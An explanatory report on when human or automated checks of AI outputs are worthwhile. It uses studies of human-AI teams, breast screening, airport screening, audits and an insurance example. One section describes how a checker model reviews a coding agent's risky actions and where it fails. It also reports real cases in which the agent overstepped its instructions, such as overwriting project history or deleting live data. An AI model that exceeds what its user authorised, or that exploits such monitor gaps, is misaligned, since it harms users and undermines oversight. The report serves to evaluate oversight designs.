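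Nobody has a reliable way of knowing when to choose a person's answer over the AI's. Shi and colleagues tested rules that chose between the two according to how confident the people and the AI were. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, the best rule for each averaged 0.3 percentage points below the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining people and AI gained only 0.4 points over AI alone. Shi and colleagues had picked questions that are difficult for AI, so a claims handler would have far fewer chances to correct the AI than the people in their study did.

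Showing people the AI's ideas made them worse at correcting it. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups that saw three possible answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for groups that didn't. On questions that Sonnet got right, groups that saw the answers did 7.3 points better. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an employer who tracked only that would have missed the large drop in corrected errors.

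Combining separate judgements seems to work better. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases, in which pooled diagnoses from doctors and AI models were more accurate than those from groups of only doctors or only models. By contrast, Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which radiologists with access to an AI did no better on average than those without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as separate evidence, even though they were often based on information the radiologists had already seen.

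### Automated checking

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions before they happen. According to Anthropic, a fast filter first flags actions that might be dangerous, leaning towards blocking them, and a slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions. The checker receives the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

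Anthropic ran this checker on the 1,053 dangerous commands it had covertly shown to paid testers. The checker blocked 937 (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers had refused six of the commands it missed, so the checker and testers together would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the checker missed. They would have refused about 17 if they had been as good at spotting these as the rest. Some commands were apparently hard for both the testers and the checker to spot, so the testers were a poor backup. Developers who know their own project might catch more of the commands that a checker misses.

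The false alarm rate matters too, because a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the checker would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000. These false alarms usually cause little disruption, because Claude looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

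The same test included 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and the checker let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

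Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, auto mode's percentage would also look lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if it were no safer.

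The checker and the agent may also share blind spots. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and either model. The two models come from different companies, so buying the checker from another supplier may not solve the problem. Anthropic's test with paid testers could not reveal such blind spots, because the dangerous commands were planted rather than chosen by Claude. An insurer could make its automated check more independent by giving it information that the claims system doesn't use, such as payment records, and by having people audit some of what it lets through.

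### Directing attention by risk

The strongest evidence for selectively reducing human checks comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard screening or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

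Breast screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with about the same false alarm rate. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. If the other 10% went to two, radiologists did 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction that roughly matches the reported figure.

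Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers that doctors found either at screening or in roughly the next two years, compared with 73.8% without AI, but this gap probably exaggerates the benefit to patients. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. But only 11 fewer came to light later (82 compared with 93), a difference that could easily be due to chance. If all the additional cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, the later number should have fallen much further. Some were probably slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have found, or that would never have caused harm. Still, radiologists missed no more cancers with AI, while doing little more than half the reading.

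The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from sorting the mammograms and how much from marking suspicious areas. The radiologists were also fairly experienced, and the trial covered only one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

This design is weakest when the AI gives a low score to a woman who has cancer. Only one radiologist then reads her mammogram, and the AI may not have marked the tumour. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a more cautious arrangement, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score is high, the case goes to a joint discussion even if both radiologists saw nothing wrong. This keeps the radiologists' initial judgements separate from the AI's but doesn't reduce the number of mammograms they read.

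The same trial also supports removing people from the review. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist working with the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The AI alone found about 2% fewer than two radiologists, which still met the trial's standard for being no worse.

An insurer can use this approach only if it can predict which claims its system will get wrong. In the earlier example, the most difficult tenth of claims contained three quarters of the errors. If the risk scores were no better than random, that tenth would contain only a tenth of the errors. An AI model's own confidence may be a poor guide. In Shi's study, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The mammography system was a specialist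 tool, trained and tested by its developers on more than 200,000 examinations. An insurer could test its own scores on closed claims before relying on them.

An organisation that reviews only some cases also has to decide which risks count. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) warns that using a poor measure of loss to choose cases can take review away from people whose interests the measure leaves out. For example, an insurer that ranks claims by their value in euros may never check the refusal of a €300 claim from someone who can't afford to replace a fridge.

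### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can't simply copy the AI's answer if they have to decide before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others with 199 people who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. Some chose first and then saw the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

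Later results conflict on whether answering before seeing the AI's suggestion reduces over-reliance. It did in Swaroop's alien-medicine experiment, but Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite when about 300 people predicted whether students would graduate. The AI was wrong about four of the 15 students, and answering first raised the odds of accepting its wrong predictions by about 58%. Participants who answered first took 16.4 minutes on average, compared with 13.8 for the others. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the time spent on a first answer made these participants more open to the AI's suggestion.

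Deciding first can also lead to under-reliance. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with clinicians, had more encouraging results. Clinicians who got an AI's opinion after forming their own scored 14.9% higher on decisions about what to do next than clinicians with only conventional resources. They took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first, but this difference could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions raised the 688 seconds to 723. The higher scores are evidence that AI helped clinicians who decided first, but not that deciding first was better than seeing the AI's opinion first.

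On a claims desk, having handlers decide before they see the AI's answer would use up much of the labour the AI was meant to save. It can also add errors if the AI is much more accurate than the handler. Suppose the AI is wrong on two claims in 1,000 and a handler working alone is wrong on 100. They will disagree on about 100 claims, and the AI will be right on about 98% of those. If the handler keeps their own answer in one in ten disagreements, then over 5,000 claims they will correct about one error and introduce about 50. Sending disagreements to a second person would help. Without that, deciding first is better suited to a small sample of claims, or to types of claim that handlers judge at least as well as the AI.

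### Planted errors in airport security

Airports use planted errors in everyday work. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener decides whether to stop the bag. The system then reveals that the weapon was not real. This gives the screener feedback and lets the airport measure the catch rate, which would be hard to do with real weapons because they are rare and nobody knows how many get through.

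The accuracy of the measure depends on the planted images. Screeners may recognise images they have seen before, or notice flaws where the software has inserted a weapon. They may also do well on familiar guns and knives but miss a new kind of bomb. Similarly, an insurer that planted only wrong dates would learn little about whether its handlers notice a misread policy clause.

A high catch rate doesn't prove that screeners improve the result. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that both novice and expert baggage screeners are often less accurate with an AI's help than the AI is alone. A screener who stopped every bag would catch every planted weapon, so an airport also has to count needless searches. To measure what screeners add to an AI, the airport should count the planted weapons they catch that the AI missed.

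### Random audits

A random audit measures how many errors remain after all the other checks. Auditors choose finished outputs at random and work out the right answers, preferably without seeing the AI's. If 0.5% of outputs are wrong, an audit of 200 has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of finding no errors. The organisation would need to audit about 600 outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even then, the estimated error rate will be rough. An audit of 600 would find three errors on average, and finding exactly three is compatible with true error rates from about 0.1% to 1.5%.

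If a thorough audit takes 30 minutes per claim and costs €15, auditing 600 claims costs €9,000. The insurer with 50,000 claims a month would spend far more, €250,000, on reviewing every claim. But at an error rate of 0.5%, 250 of the 50,000 claims are wrong, and the audit directly corrects about three of them.

Audits can uncover more errors when an AI system repeats the same mistake. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 flood claims from one town. An audit of 600 claims out of 50,000 has about a 70% chance of including at least one of them, and the insurer can then search for the rest. A single example would be much less useful for tracing 100 unrelated mistakes by human handlers.

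### Waymo's cars without drivers

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has removed the person who could take over the wheel. Its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A driver monitoring the car might prevent some of the remaining crashes, but would struggle to stay alert while almost nothing happens, as Bainbridge described. They might also cause crashes by taking over when the car was driving correctly. Given this record, it is hard to justify having a driver who only monitors the car.

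However, the average is a poor guide to performance in unusual situations. In 2026, some of Waymo's cars mishandled an unusual road closure that a person in each car might well have understood.

People can still oversee driverless cars as a group, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. They can, for example, keep the cars off one kind of road while allowing them on others. Systemic oversight is easier with cars than with insurance claims, because other people can see a car in a closed lane. A wrongly refused claim looks like any other refusal, so an insurer that removes its claims handlers has to search for its system's errors.

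### Matching the check to the decision

The more an error costs and the harder it is to undo, the lower the error rate has to be before an organisation can drop a check. The table applies the break-even rule to a €5 check that catches 60% of errors, and gives a suggested arrangement for a system that gets 0.2% of each kind of decision wrong.

| Decision | Loss per error | Break-even error rate | Possible arrangement |
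|---|---|---|---|
| Payment the insurer can usually recover | €200 | 4.2% | Automatic payment, with random audits |
| Ordinary claim | €2,000 | 0.42% | Human review of the riskiest tenth, with random audits |
| House-fire claim | €50,000 | 0.017% | Human review of every claim |

Making an error reversible can be cheaper than catching it. If a two-day delay allowed the insurer to stop 90% of wrong payments, the average loss per wrong payment would fall from €2,000 to €200, and full review would be worthwhile only at error rates of 4.2% or more. The delay helps only if someone is likely to notice the mistake in time. A car rental firm soon notices that its bookings have disappeared, but a claimant may not know that a refusal was wrong.

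Reviewers can concentrate on irreversible actions. In Anthropic's data on agents, only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. At that rate, a firm that required approval only for those actions would interrupt its staff about once every 125 actions, which might be rare enough for them to read each request. The firm would also need to state the consequence in each request, such as "this deletes the customers' bookings", instead of showing a storage volume's ID.

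Each check also affects the value of the next one. At an error rate of 0.5%, a €5 human review of an ordinary claim prevents an average loss of €6. If an automated checker first removes 89% of the errors, the same review prevents an average loss of only about 66 cents, and even less if reviewers tend to miss the same errors as the checker. The insurer would then do better to spend the money on audits, or on reviewers who have information that the checker lacks. That information is useful only if it could change the decision, as *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* argues.

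An organisation that doesn't know its error rate should keep the check while it audits enough outputs to find out. Before removing the check, it can decide what would bring it back. For example, the insurer could restore full review of ordinary claims if a monthly audit of 600 found four or more errors. If the error rate stayed at 0.2%, this would happen by chance in about 3% of months. If the rate rose to 1%, the first monthly audit would have about an 85% chance of triggering full review.
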